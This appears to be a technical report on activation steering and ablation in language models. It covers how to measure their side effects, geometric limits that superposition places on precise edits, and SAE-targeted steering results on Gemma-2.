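# Steering and ablation methods designed to reduce side effects, and what they show about superposition

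## What side effects do steering and ablation have, and how are they measured?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A researcher finds a pattern of these numbers that goes with a concept, such as flattery, and adds more of it. Ablation removes the pattern instead. Both tend to have side effects, which are unplanned changes beyond the target concept. For example, a model steered toward flattery may also get worse at arithmetic or repeat itself.

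### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from one running activation vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model in this field, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

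A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a piece of code containing a bug. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a large model probably represents far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent this many features by letting their directions overlap a little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading an activation along one feature's direction then also picks up some of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. This interference, or crosstalk, stays small as long as few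 features are active at once.

Since nobody knows a model's features in advance, researchers estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on this token, and dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction the SAE assigns to it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is an error term that the SAE does not explain.

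### The basic edits

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength; a negative α pushes away from the concept. One source for v is an SAE decoder vector. Another is a set of paired examples, one of each pair showing the behavior and the other its opposite. Averaging the differences between their activations gives the difference-in-means vector:

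v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Adding this vector is called contrastive activation addition (CAA). *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) points out that α alone is a poor measure of steering strength, because the length of the residual stream vector changes with depth and differs between models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer.

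Directional ablation removes whatever the activation holds along a direction r of length one:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The product h·r gives the component of h along r, and ablation subtracts that component from h. If h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then h·r = 3 and the result is (0, 4). After ablation, h′·r is zero on every input. Addition moves all activations by the same amount, while ablation moves each one by an amount that depends on its component along r, so an activation with no such component doesn't change. A third edit, clamping, sets a feature's activation to a chosen value, regardless of its previous value.

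### What counts as a side effect

A side effect of steering or ablation should be understood as any change in behavior or internal features that the edit's designer did not intend, good or bad. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly narrower definition for steering, counting only damage to some behavior B from a procedure that should improve behavior A. The broader definition also covers unintended gains. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that weak steering sometimes raises a model's score on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction removes the gain or turns it into a loss. Side effects that arise because feature directions overlap are called interference. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found side effects to be common across 67 behaviors.

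### The measures and their blind spots

One way to measure side effects is to compare a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions with and without the edit, but this can miss losses in skills the questions don't test. Raj steered four chat models on seven behaviors, in both directions, and in each case chose the setting with the largest effect that kept accuracy losses within three percentage points on three benchmarks of academic knowledge, science questions and everyday situations. Raj then kept these settings fixed and ran tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average. The test used only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction showed a drop clearly outside the noise, so the average is more reliable than any single result. Still, limiting losses on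 three benchmarks did not prevent losses on a fourth. Multiple-choice benchmarks also cannot detect when a model fails to end its answers. When Raj let the models write freely, some settings made Llama 3.1 run past 4,096 tokens without finishing.

Researchers often have a second language model grade the coherence of free-text answers. The steering benchmark *AxBench* (2025) grades the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency separately, because a judge giving a single combined grade tended to overlook a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. The fluency grade is meant to catch strings of on-topic fragments that make no sense. Yang and colleagues reuse these grades, and their fluency prompt tells the judge to disregard relevance and informativeness, so a well-written answer that has become more biased or false can still get full marks for fluency. Shi and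 colleagues similarly criticize AxBench for having no explicit test of whether steering changed other concepts. The grades are also noisy. In AxBench's own check, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as human raters agreed with one another (0.57).

**Perplexity**, which can be computed without a judge, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each next token. It rises when a text becomes less predictable to the model. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) finds that as steering strength increases, perplexity stays flat at first, then rises sharply along with a burst of repetition. The paper sets the strength just below the point where the sharp rise begins. This is a sensible way to avoid gibberish, but flat perplexity is weak evidence that nothing else has changed, because perplexity is an average over all tokens and a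 shift in the model's opinions may alter only a few of them. When researchers measure perplexity on the steered model's own output, dull and repetitive text can even get a good (low) score.

**Divergence of the next-token distribution** picks up smaller changes. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original probabilities p with the steered ones q:

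KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The sum runs over all tokens w, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Yu and colleagues average it over the positions in each text and then over texts, so that long answers do not count for more. The divergence does not measure how much the meaning changes, and swapping one synonym for another can raise it as much as swapping "yes" for "no". Raj illustrated this with a control experiment, scaling random directions until the divergence they caused on unrelated prompts was within 10% of that caused by the CAA vectors. The CAA vectors moved the probability of the target behavior by 0.124 on average, while the random directions barely moved it.

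Much of the KL divergence seems to reflect the size of the edit. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the divergence on unrelated prompts had a correlation of 0.96 with the length of the steering vector across 27 groups of concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Raj found that the logarithm of perplexity also rose with the relative size of the edit (a rank correlation of 0.82). KL computed on fixed texts cannot capture small deviations that build on one another as the model writes, because each comparison starts from the same preceding words.

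**Movement of other SAE features** comes closer to showing which concepts changed. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds one decoder vector to the activation, reads a later layer through another SAE, and counts how many features in a fixed panel changed by more than 0.05. The count can only include features that the SAE's dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. A plain count also includes expected changes as damage, such as a rise in a San Francisco feature when a researcher turns up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

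**Probes** measure side effects on concepts that researchers have named in advance. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept in the activations. Researchers train it on unedited activations, freeze it, and apply it after the edit to check, for example, that it still classifies the text as French. Shi and colleagues describe such a test by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues on a model of clinical recordings. The team clamped a growing share of SAE features to values typical of a target group, used frozen probes to track the target concept and the others, and subtracted the gap that random clamping would produce. In some cases, age and disease were so entangled that the team could not suppress either one alone.

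A probe can detect side effects only on concepts that someone thought to test, and it may read along a direction that the model doesn't use. If the probe's direction differs from the feature's readout direction, which is the direction along which later computation reads the feature, the probe can flag a harmless change or miss a harmful one.

Which method looks best can depend on the measure used. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two ways of finding a steering vector that reduces false claims about the world in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector from principal component analysis also reduced claims that contradict the text in the prompt, while the CAA vector increased them. Yang and colleagues scored steering methods on eleven side-effect metrics and found that the metrics rank the methods differently. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

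### Comparing methods at equal effect

An edit that has no effect gets a perfect score on all of these measures, and one that has very little effect gets a nearly perfect score, so it is easy to mistake a weak edit for a precise one.

Take an invented example. Two methods should make a model write more formally, and without steering 20% of its answers are formal. At its default strength, method A raises the share to 80% and costs 6 points on a mathematics test. Method B, at its own default, raises the share to 35% and costs 1 point. B looks much cleaner. Now adjust the strengths until both methods reach the same share:

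| | Points lost at 35% formal | Points lost at 80% formal |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 6 |
| Method B | 1 | 9 |

Method B does more damage at either level. It looked clean only because it was steering weakly.

Dividing the damage by the effect still gives a misleading comparison, because damage can grow faster than effect, as the bend in the perplexity curves suggests. At the default settings, A loses 1 point for every 10 points of formality it gains and B only about 0.7, so B still seems better. Subtraction can also hide side effects. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a judge to compare steered answers with unsteered ones. It takes the share of steered answers that put more emphasis on the target value and subtracts the share that put more emphasis on other values. A method that scores 90% on the target and 70% on the others gets the same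 result as one that scores 70% and 50%, although only the first has changed the emphasis on the other values.

In published comparisons, a method can appear to have few side effects because it steers weakly. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's largest effect among settings whose fluency and relevance pass a threshold. On a test of steering emotions, raising that threshold from 75 to 90 out of 100 reduced CAA's measured effect by 94 points. It did not reduce the effect of another method, SEA, which had steered so weakly that its answers already passed the stricter threshold. In SteeringSafety, one method had some of the best ratios of effect to side effects for social bias, even though it had little effect on bias.

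Comparing the side effects of different methods requires first matching the methods on their on-target effect, meaning how far each one moves the behavior it is supposed to move. Matching them on nominal strength is not enough. Yu and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 in all their steered conditions, which equalizes the intended size of the push, but the on-target effects can still differ. They reported those effects, so a reader can check each case. Duan matched groups of SAE features on their predicted effect on the output and then checked the actual effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups' actual effects were nearly equal (12.82 and 12.85), which makes the difference in collateral movement believable. In the small model Pythia-70M, they were not, and Duan treats that comparison as unconfirmed.

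Yang and colleagues plot each method's side effects against its effect at every strength and compare the whole curves. Whenever a steering method they tested had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt, it also caused more side effects on average. This result hardly depended on how they weighted the eleven metrics, unless a few metrics got nearly all the weight.

### The question behind the measurements

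If a method still has side effects after a fair comparison, the method itself may be part of the cause. The examples used to build a steering vector may differ in more than the intended concept, or the steering may be strong enough to push activations outside the model's normal range. In an extreme case, Templeton and colleagues clamped features to 100 times their usual maximum, and the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

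Part of the cause may also lie in the model. Yu and colleagues suspect that side effects arise because features share the same coordinates, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) likewise considers them more likely when the target feature is entangled with other behaviors. If the tools are at fault, better ones should bring side effects close to zero while the edit keeps its full effect. If side effects follow from how models store features, better tools should reduce them, but some should remain whatever the vector, strength or timing.

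## If features share directions, can any edit touch only one of them?

For an idealized layer, geometry sets a minimum on the interference an edit must cause. This minimum depends only on the number of features the layer represents, n, and the number of dimensions it has, d.

### The least interference an edit can cause

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the readout directions of the features, each of length one. Later computation reads feature j from an activation h as rⱼ·h, so an edit that adds a vector s changes this reading by rⱼ·s. Suppose the edit should raise feature i by one unit, so rᵢ·s = 1. To change only feature i, the edit must also satisfy rⱼ·s = 0 for every j ≠ i.

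When n is larger than d, the directions have to overlap. The most even arrangement is a tight frame, in which the readout directions together cover every direction of the space equally. For any vector s, the squared changes in all n readings then add up to

Σⱼ (rⱼ·s)² = (n/d)|s|²

where |s| is the length of s. Since rᵢ has length one, s needs a length of at least 1 to raise feature i by 1. The sum is therefore at least n/d. The target accounts for 1 of this, which leaves the other features with

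Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rⱼ·s)² ≥ n/d − 1

The choice s = rᵢ meets this limit exactly, and every other choice does worse.

Gemma-2-2B has a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token, and a common size for its SAEs is 16,384 features. If those were the model's real features and they were evenly spread, the squared changes in the features other than the target would total at least 16,384/2,304 − 1, or about 6.1. Dividing that by the other 16,383 features and taking the square root gives a typical change of about 0.02, or 2% of the change in the target. With a million features, the total would rise to about 433, but the typical change would still be about 0.02, because it approaches 1/√2,304 as the number of features grows.

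This report adapts the limit for edits from published results about reading features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, fix the directions along which a model writes its features and look for the linear reading of one feature that picks up the least of the others. The algebra is the same when the readings are fixed and the edit is chosen freely. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, prove the same minimum for all features together. Both results are related to the Welch bound of 1974, under which at least one pair of directions must overlap by at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For the Gemma numbers, that is also about 0.02.

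The limit also applies to edits other than fixed steering vectors. At any one token, every edit changes the activation by some vector, and if that vector raises the target by one unit, the other readings change by at least n/d − 1 in total. Clamping and conditional steering can alter the size of the vector or which tokens receive it, but they cannot reduce the changes in the other readings below this minimum for a given change in the target.

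### How real models differ from the ideal

Real features may be spread unevenly. For an arbitrary arrangement, Borobia and colleagues give the minimum interference for feature i as 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the feature's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the fraction of a dimension that the feature doesn't share with others. A feature that shares none of its dimension has a leverage of 1, and an edit can change it without interference. But the leverages of all features add up to d, so a higher leverage for one feature leaves less for the rest, and the average minimum over all features is at least n/d − 1.

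Training can distribute these shares unequally. Ahnouch and Elaachak trained small networks to store 80 features in 20 dimensions. When all features mattered equally to the training objective, the first feature had as much interference as the median one. When importance declined from each feature to the next, the most important one had only about a quarter as much as the median. An edit to an important feature may therefore have much smaller side effects than we would expect from the average.

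Borobia and colleagues measured how uneven the directions in real models are, using 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders and 16 from the layers of a small language model. When they treated the columns as feature directions, the least possible interference was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum for evenly spread directions. Random directions were within 0.05% of that minimum. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy of a model were within 0.7%, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned rather than from SAE training itself, though this comparison used only one pair of models. If the SAE directions resemble the model's own readouts, n/d − 1 is a good estimate of the average for edits.

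The figure of 2% per feature is a poor guide to any particular feature, however. Borobia and colleagues give an extreme example, a layer that stores several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions. With seven copies, editing one feature moves its six copies by a full unit each and leaves every other feature unchanged. The total is 6, nearly the same as in the Gemma calculation, but it falls entirely on those six features.

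Correlated features also depart from the ideal. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that networks can arrange such features so that their overlap helps, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights arranged related features in clusters. In a cluster, more of the interference from an edit should affect related concepts, which a user may not mind or may even want.

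Finally, later computation is not a fixed set of linear readings. Duan approximates the effect of steering on a later feature by the dot product of the added vector with that feature's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the feature fastest. The gradient then serves as the readout direction. Because it can differ from token to token and the approximation holds only for small edits, the limit is best understood as applying to such edits at a single token.

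### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three readout directions in a plane, at 120° to one another. Each pair has a dot product of −1/2, and n/d − 1 is 1/2. The three directions add up to zero, so the changes in the three readings must also add up to zero. If an edit raises the reading for feature 1 by 1, the readings for features 2 and 3 must fall by a total of 1, and the designer can only choose how to divide the fall between them.

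| Edit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Squared change in 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add r₁ | +1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Add s, chosen to spare feature 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Subtract r₁ | −1 | +1/2 | +1/2 | 1/2 |
| Subtract s | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Adding r₁ causes the minimum possible side effects. With r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), the vector that leaves feature 2 unchanged is s = (1, 0.58), and adding it causes twice that minimum.

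*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store red, green and blue in two numbers. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red and a much lighter salmon end up at the same point. Subtracting red therefore changes the two numbers exactly as adding equal amounts of green and blue does, so no method can distinguish the two edits.

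Whether the interference matters depends on what later computation does with the readings. Suppose it passes them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Starting from an activation of zero, adding s produces the readings 1, 0 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Feature 3 stays inactive, so the edit appears to affect only feature 1. Subtracting s produces −1, 0 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 1, so feature 3 becomes active although nothing in the input activated it.

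The triangle also shows why the edit with the least total interference is not always the best one. Suppose feature 2 is active with strength 1 before the edit, so the readings are −1/2, 1 and −1/2. Adding r₁ changes them to 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which halves feature 2. Adding s changes them to 1/2, 1 and −3/2, which leaves feature 2 at full strength. Adding s causes twice as much total interference, but all of it falls on feature 3, where the ReLU outputs zero both before and after the edit.

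Subtraction does no harm if it removes only what a feature contributed. If feature 1 alone is active with strength 1, subtracting r₁ brings all three readings to zero. Subtracting r₁ a second time raises the readings for features 2 and 3 to 1/2. Subtracting a fixed vector causes this kind of error whenever the concept it is meant to suppress is absent or weaker than expected.

Interference can fall below the Welch bound when the readings of features are weak, but not once those readings are rescaled to full size. Using the same triangle, Borobia and colleagues shrink the readings of its three features to between a tenth and a twentieth of their normal size. The largest interference drops to 1/20, a tenth of the Welch bound of 1/2. When they rescale each reading to full size, the interference is exactly 1/2 again.

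### How sparsity and thresholds hide interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies small networks trained to store many features in few dimensions, gives the standard account of how networks can work despite interference. Features that are rarely active rarely interfere with one another, and a nonlinear readout can filter out small amounts of interference. A ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so negative interference has no effect when only one feature is active. A negative bias, which subtracts a constant from every reading before the ReLU, can also remove small positive interference. The bias weakens genuine signals too, so it can't be arbitrarily large.

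Sparsity makes the 6.1 in the Gemma calculation less worrying. Suppose 100 features are active on a token and thresholds hide the rest. The squared changes in those 100 readings add up to only about 0.04 on average. The vector of those changes has a length of about 0.19, compared with 1 for the intended change and about 2.5 for the changes across all features. This estimate assumes that the active features overlap with the target no more than others do, which is doubtful for features that tend to occur together.

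A threshold can separate active features from inactive ones only if few enough are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either on or off, and ask when a ReLU with suitable biases identifies exactly the ones that are on. The number of active features can grow only in proportion to √d if every possible combination has to work, but like d/log n if nearly all random combinations are enough. They also derive an exact limit for arrangements in which every pair of directions overlaps equally. If such an arrangement exists at Gemma's dimensions, the limit is 26 active features in the worst case.

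Computation that reads features linearly, without a threshold, needs more width. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) cites a result by Garg and colleagues that the width must grow roughly with k² for one linear readout to recover every combination of k active features to within a small error. Shi and colleagues contrast this with methods that solve for the active features separately on each input, which need a width roughly proportional to k. Those methods take many steps, and it is unclear how closely a transformer layer could imitate them.

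Steering uses up some of the margin that thresholds provide. Suppose, with the Gemma dimensions again, that 20 features are active at strength 1, the threshold is 1/2, and overlaps vary randomly around zero with a typical size of 0.02. We can then add one more feature's direction at increasing strength and count how many inactive features cross the threshold.

| Strength of the edit | Inactive features that cross the threshold, on average |
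|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | about 150 |
| 20 | about 1,700 |

Each reading changes in proportion to the strength, but the number of visible errors jumps. This calculation is for random directions and isn't a prediction for Gemma, but it suggests one explanation for the sudden rise in perplexity in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. The perplexity curves alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because pushing activations outside their usual range could produce the same rise.

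### What it costs to protect chosen features

In a tight frame with n > d, no vector can change the target feature's reading without changing at least one other feature's reading. A vector can still leave a chosen group of features unchanged if the target's readout direction lies outside the group's span, which is the set of all weighted sums of the group's readout directions. The designer takes the part of the target's direction that is perpendicular to the span and scales it until adding it raises the target's reading by 1. This wouldn't work if the target's direction were in the span, because any vector that left the group's readings unchanged would then leave the target's reading unchanged too.

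Ahnouch and Elaachak prove the corresponding result for reading and show that the shortest suitable vector has length 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the target's direction and the span. In the triangle, r₁ lies at 60° to the line through r₂, so sparing feature 2 requires a vector of length about 1.15. Directions r₂ and r₃ span the plane, so no suitable vector can spare both features.

In 2,304 dimensions, an edit could in principle spare up to 2,303 features exactly. A longer vector causes more interference among all the features outside the group, however. For groups with randomly scattered directions, the tight-frame formula gives these approximate costs:

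| Features spared | Length of the edit | Total squared interference with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 53 |

Protecting 100 random features has almost no downside, which is encouraging if only a few hundred are active at a time. But the features most worth protecting are often closely related to the target. If the target's direction lies 10° from their span, the edit must be 5.8 times as long as an edit that protects nothing, and the total rises to about 235.

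A long vector also magnifies errors in the estimated directions. If the estimate of a protected feature's direction is slightly wrong, the remaining effect on that feature can be as large as the error times the length of the edit. Ahnouch and Elaachak demonstrate the equivalent problem for reading features in a synthetic test, where a refusal score has to ignore the language of the prompt. They built three cases with identical measured overlap. In one, the exact solution had length 1.35 and classified 99.99% of held-out examples correctly. In another, it had length 92 and classified 52% correctly, which is close to chance. In the third, no exact solution existed because the target direction lay inside the span of the directions to be ignored. The amount of overlap alone therefore doesn't indicate whether an edit can avoid a group of features.

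A compromise can give up exact protection for a shorter vector. In the case with length 92, the best compromise removed about 13% of the unwanted variation, compared with 71% in the easy case. On a real multilingual text encoder, the exact solution worsened results on new data, while the compromise did not.

SAE-targeted steering protects features by selecting a vector based on its measured effects on SAE features. *AlphaSteer* (2025), a form of conditional steering, protects inputs with an edit that barely changes activations from harmless prompts. Both methods offer protection only to the extent that the chosen features or inputs represent what the model will need.

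### Other causes of side effects

A reduction in side effects is evidence about superposition only if overlap caused them. At least four other causes could produce the same symptoms.

A steering vector can be contaminated by a second feature even when the two features' directions don't overlap. Suppose formality and answer length have perpendicular directions, but the formal examples used to build a steering vector also tend to be longer. The difference-in-means vector might then be the formality direction plus half the length direction, and steering with it would lengthen answers.

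*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested this problem on artificial activations with known feature directions. It measured the distance between the two groups of examples relative to the scatter within each group. This separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction, but almost no correlation (−0.01) with the largest overlap between features. Across six language models and 38 datasets, the same measure had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering worked. The paper did not measure side effects, but a vector that doesn't match its target direction must point partly in other directions.

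A very strong edit can push activations outside their usual range, where later layers may respond unpredictably and the linear approximation no longer applies. This can happen even in a layer with a separate dimension for every feature.

A model may use one feature to compute another, so an edit that directly changes only its target can still have side effects. For example, if the model uses formality to suppress jokes, raising formality will reduce humor even if the directions for formality and humor are orthogonal. This side effect comes from the model's normal computation.

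The features in an SAE's dictionary may not be the model's features. Shi and colleagues explain that an SAE can score well while splitting one of the model's features into several entries. Editing one entry then also changes its near-duplicates, so a count of changed features shows damage where there may be none. Borobia and colleagues point to dead features, which never become active but still alter the calculated minimum for every other feature. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

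These causes call for different remedies. The table gives expectations that follow from the causes themselves, not measured results.

| Cause | Designs that should help | Designs that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | Vectors that spare the features in use; clamping that removes only what a feature contributed; a wider, sparser layer | More training examples for a direction that is already accurate |
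| Contaminated direction | Better-matched examples; vectors optimized to avoid unwanted effects | A wider layer with a vector from the same flawed examples |
| Activations outside the usual range | Clamping to a normal level; erasure with the smallest possible change | A more accurate direction at the same excessive strength |
| Dependence between behaviors | A separate edit that holds the second behavior constant | Any improvement to the first vector alone |
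| Faulty dictionary | A better dictionary; methods that don't need one | Vectors optimized against the same dictionary |

The table omits conditional and token-restricted steering because they reduce damage from all five causes wherever they leave the activations unchanged, so their success does little to identify which cause was responsible. An improvement from a wider layer would be more informative, provided the direction, the strength and the effect on the target stay comparable.

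Ahnouch and Elaachak propose a more direct test for nonlinear effects. A researcher clamps one feature and then another, then repeats the edits in the opposite order. If later computation reads the features linearly, the overlaps between reading and writing directions predict exactly how the two results differ. Any difference beyond that prediction points to nonlinear behavior, directions missing from the dictionary or an implementation mistake. In simulations with built-in nonlinear effects, this extra difference had a median rank correlation of 0.964 with the unexplained errors of three combined edits, compared with 0.269 for the overlaps alone. The test can't distinguish overlapping features from a contaminated direction, because both appear as overlap.

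Existing evidence from language models does not establish a single cause of side effects. Duan compared how well several statistics, computed before steering, predicted the side effects of SAE steering. In GPT-2-small, the best predictor was how crowded a feature's decoder vector was by its neighbors. In Pythia-70M, the best predictor of movement in other features was the decoder vector's direct effect on the output tokens. If overlap between SAE directions explained most side effects in every model, crowding should have been the best predictor in both.

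## Does choosing a better steering vector reduce the side effects?

A poorly chosen direction is the easiest cause of side effects to fix, because only v has to change in the edit h′ = h + αv. If a new vector changes the target behavior just as much with smaller side effects, the old vector caused the difference.

### What a feature detects and what it causes

Steering toward a concept can fail when done in the obvious way, by adding the decoder vector of the SAE feature that detects the concept. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder vector makes the model write digits of years, which often come next in such dates, rather than write about months. The ten features whose activation rose most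 include features for the number two and the last digit of a year, but not the month feature. Similarly, adding the decoder vector of a feature that detects the word "say" raises a feature for "hello".

Someone who wanted text about months would count the years as a side effect, but overlapping directions may not have caused them. The decoder vector signals to later layers that a date has started, and those layers continue it as usual.

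### How SAE-targeted steering works

SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS) measures what many vectors do and then works backward to a vector with the desired effect. Chalnev and colleagues measure the effect of one vector as follows:

1. Add the vector at layer 12 and let the model write a set of short texts. Let it write another set without steering.
2. Run both sets through the unsteered model and read the SAE features at layer 12.
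3. Average each feature's activity over all texts and positions, and subtract the unsteered average from the steered one.

The result is a list y of 16,384 changes, one per SAE feature. The model reads the texts without steering, so the added vector itself can't show up as a feature, and y measures only changes in what the model wrote. The method therefore misses internal changes that don't alter these short texts.

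Chalnev and colleagues collected such measurements for 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE. They adjusted the strength of each vector until the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5, so that all the vectors disturbed the model about equally. Then they scaled the vectors to length one and fitted a linear map from vectors to effects:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector of 2,304 numbers, M is a matrix with 2,304 rows and 16,384 columns, and b is a constant change that the map predicts for every vector. The largest entries of b belong to features that are active on a large share of tokens, such as a feature that is active at all but the first few positions in a text. Column j of M, written M_j, acts like a readout direction for feature j, because x·M_j is the predicted change in that feature before b is added. Unlike the idealized readouts, M_j includes the effects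 of everything that happens between the edit and the finished text.

To target feature j, SAE-TS uses

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − λ Mb/‖Mb‖

with λ = 1, and scales the result to length one. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j for its length. The second counteracts the constant change b.

This formula doesn't explicitly penalize changes to other features, but Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the training data does so indirectly. A vector that disturbs many features raises the loss quickly, so it enters the data at a low strength, and its effects look small once the vector is scaled to length one. M_j should therefore point less toward disruptive directions. They offer this explanation as an untested intuition.

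### Why not invert the map?

The more direct approach of solving for a vector that raises feature j by one unit and changes nothing else generally has no solution, because the vector would have to satisfy 16,384 equations with only 2,304 unknowns. This is the same problem of having more features than dimensions, but with measured effects instead of ideal readouts.

M has no inverse, but its pseudoinverse gives the vector with the smallest total squared error:

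x = (MMᵀ)⁻¹(M_j − Mb)

SAE-TS uses the same two terms, M_j and Mb, but scales them separately and drops the factor (MMᵀ)⁻¹. Chalnev and colleagues abandoned the pseudoinverse because this factor hurt performance so much, although in theory it should help by correcting for features that respond to similar directions. The pseudoinverse averaged 0.120 on their nine test topics, compared with 0.360 for SAE-TS and 0.129 for plain decoder vectors. On the topic of Christianity, it scored 0.0025, compared with 0.330 for SAE-TS.

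Their appendix reports this failure but doesn't explain it. One likely reason is that the factor stretches the vector along directions where M predicts only weak effects, which is where small errors in estimating M matter most. A vector that is optimal in theory for the estimated M can therefore work badly in the real model. If the columns of M were evenly spread, the factor would only change the vector's length.

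### Results on nine topics

Chalnev and colleagues tested SAE-TS on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has no chat training. They had the model continue the words "I think" for 32 tokens while steering it toward a topic such as weddings, London or conspiracies. GPT-4o-mini rated each text for topic and coherence. The final score is the product of the two ratings, each rescaled from 0 to 1, at the best steering strength. Unsteered text scored only 0.64 for coherence, so even a perfect edit would probably score well below 1.

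Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, later repeated the test and added a method of their own, feature-guided activation additions (FGAA). The average scores agree closely:

| Method | 2B model, Chalnev and colleagues | 2B model, Soo and colleagues | 9B model, Chalnev and colleagues | 9B model, Soo and colleagues |
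|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
| CAA | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | – | 0.470 | – | 0.398 |

In the original test on the 2B model, SAE-TS was best on seven of the nine topics. CAA won narrowly on Christianity and tied on conspiracies. Much of SAE-TS's average lead over CAA comes from London, where it scored 0.538 and CAA scored 0.048. Without London, SAE-TS still leads clearly, averaging about 0.34 to CAA's 0.24.

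On Gemma-2-9B, SAE-TS's lead over CAA shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08, and CAA does better on four topics. SAE-TS can only target features in the SAE's dictionary, and the SAE for this model had no feature for London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues had to combine features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

These scores combine how strongly a method steers toward the topic with how much it harms coherence. A method can score higher because it does less harm or simply because it reaches the topic at all. The second explanation applies to London, where CAA and the decoder vector failed to produce mentions of the city even at high strengths. The test does not compare the methods at equal steering effect, so it can't show how much of the average gain comes from fewer side effects.

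Another experiment by Chalnev and colleagues suggests that decoder vectors are systematically off target. They computed a single rotation that turns decoder vectors toward the directions with the matching measured effects, and applied it to every feature. With the same correction for b, the rotated vectors averaged 0.312, much closer to SAE-TS than to the plain decoder vectors. Some of that gain may come from the correction rather than the rotation.

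### Targeting several features at once

SAE-TS needs a person to pick one feature, but many concepts have no single matching feature in the dictionary. FGAA picks a group of features automatically. It averages the SAE features over examples of the desired behavior and subtracts their average over examples of undesired behavior. The method resembles CAA, but subtracts SAE features instead of raw activations.

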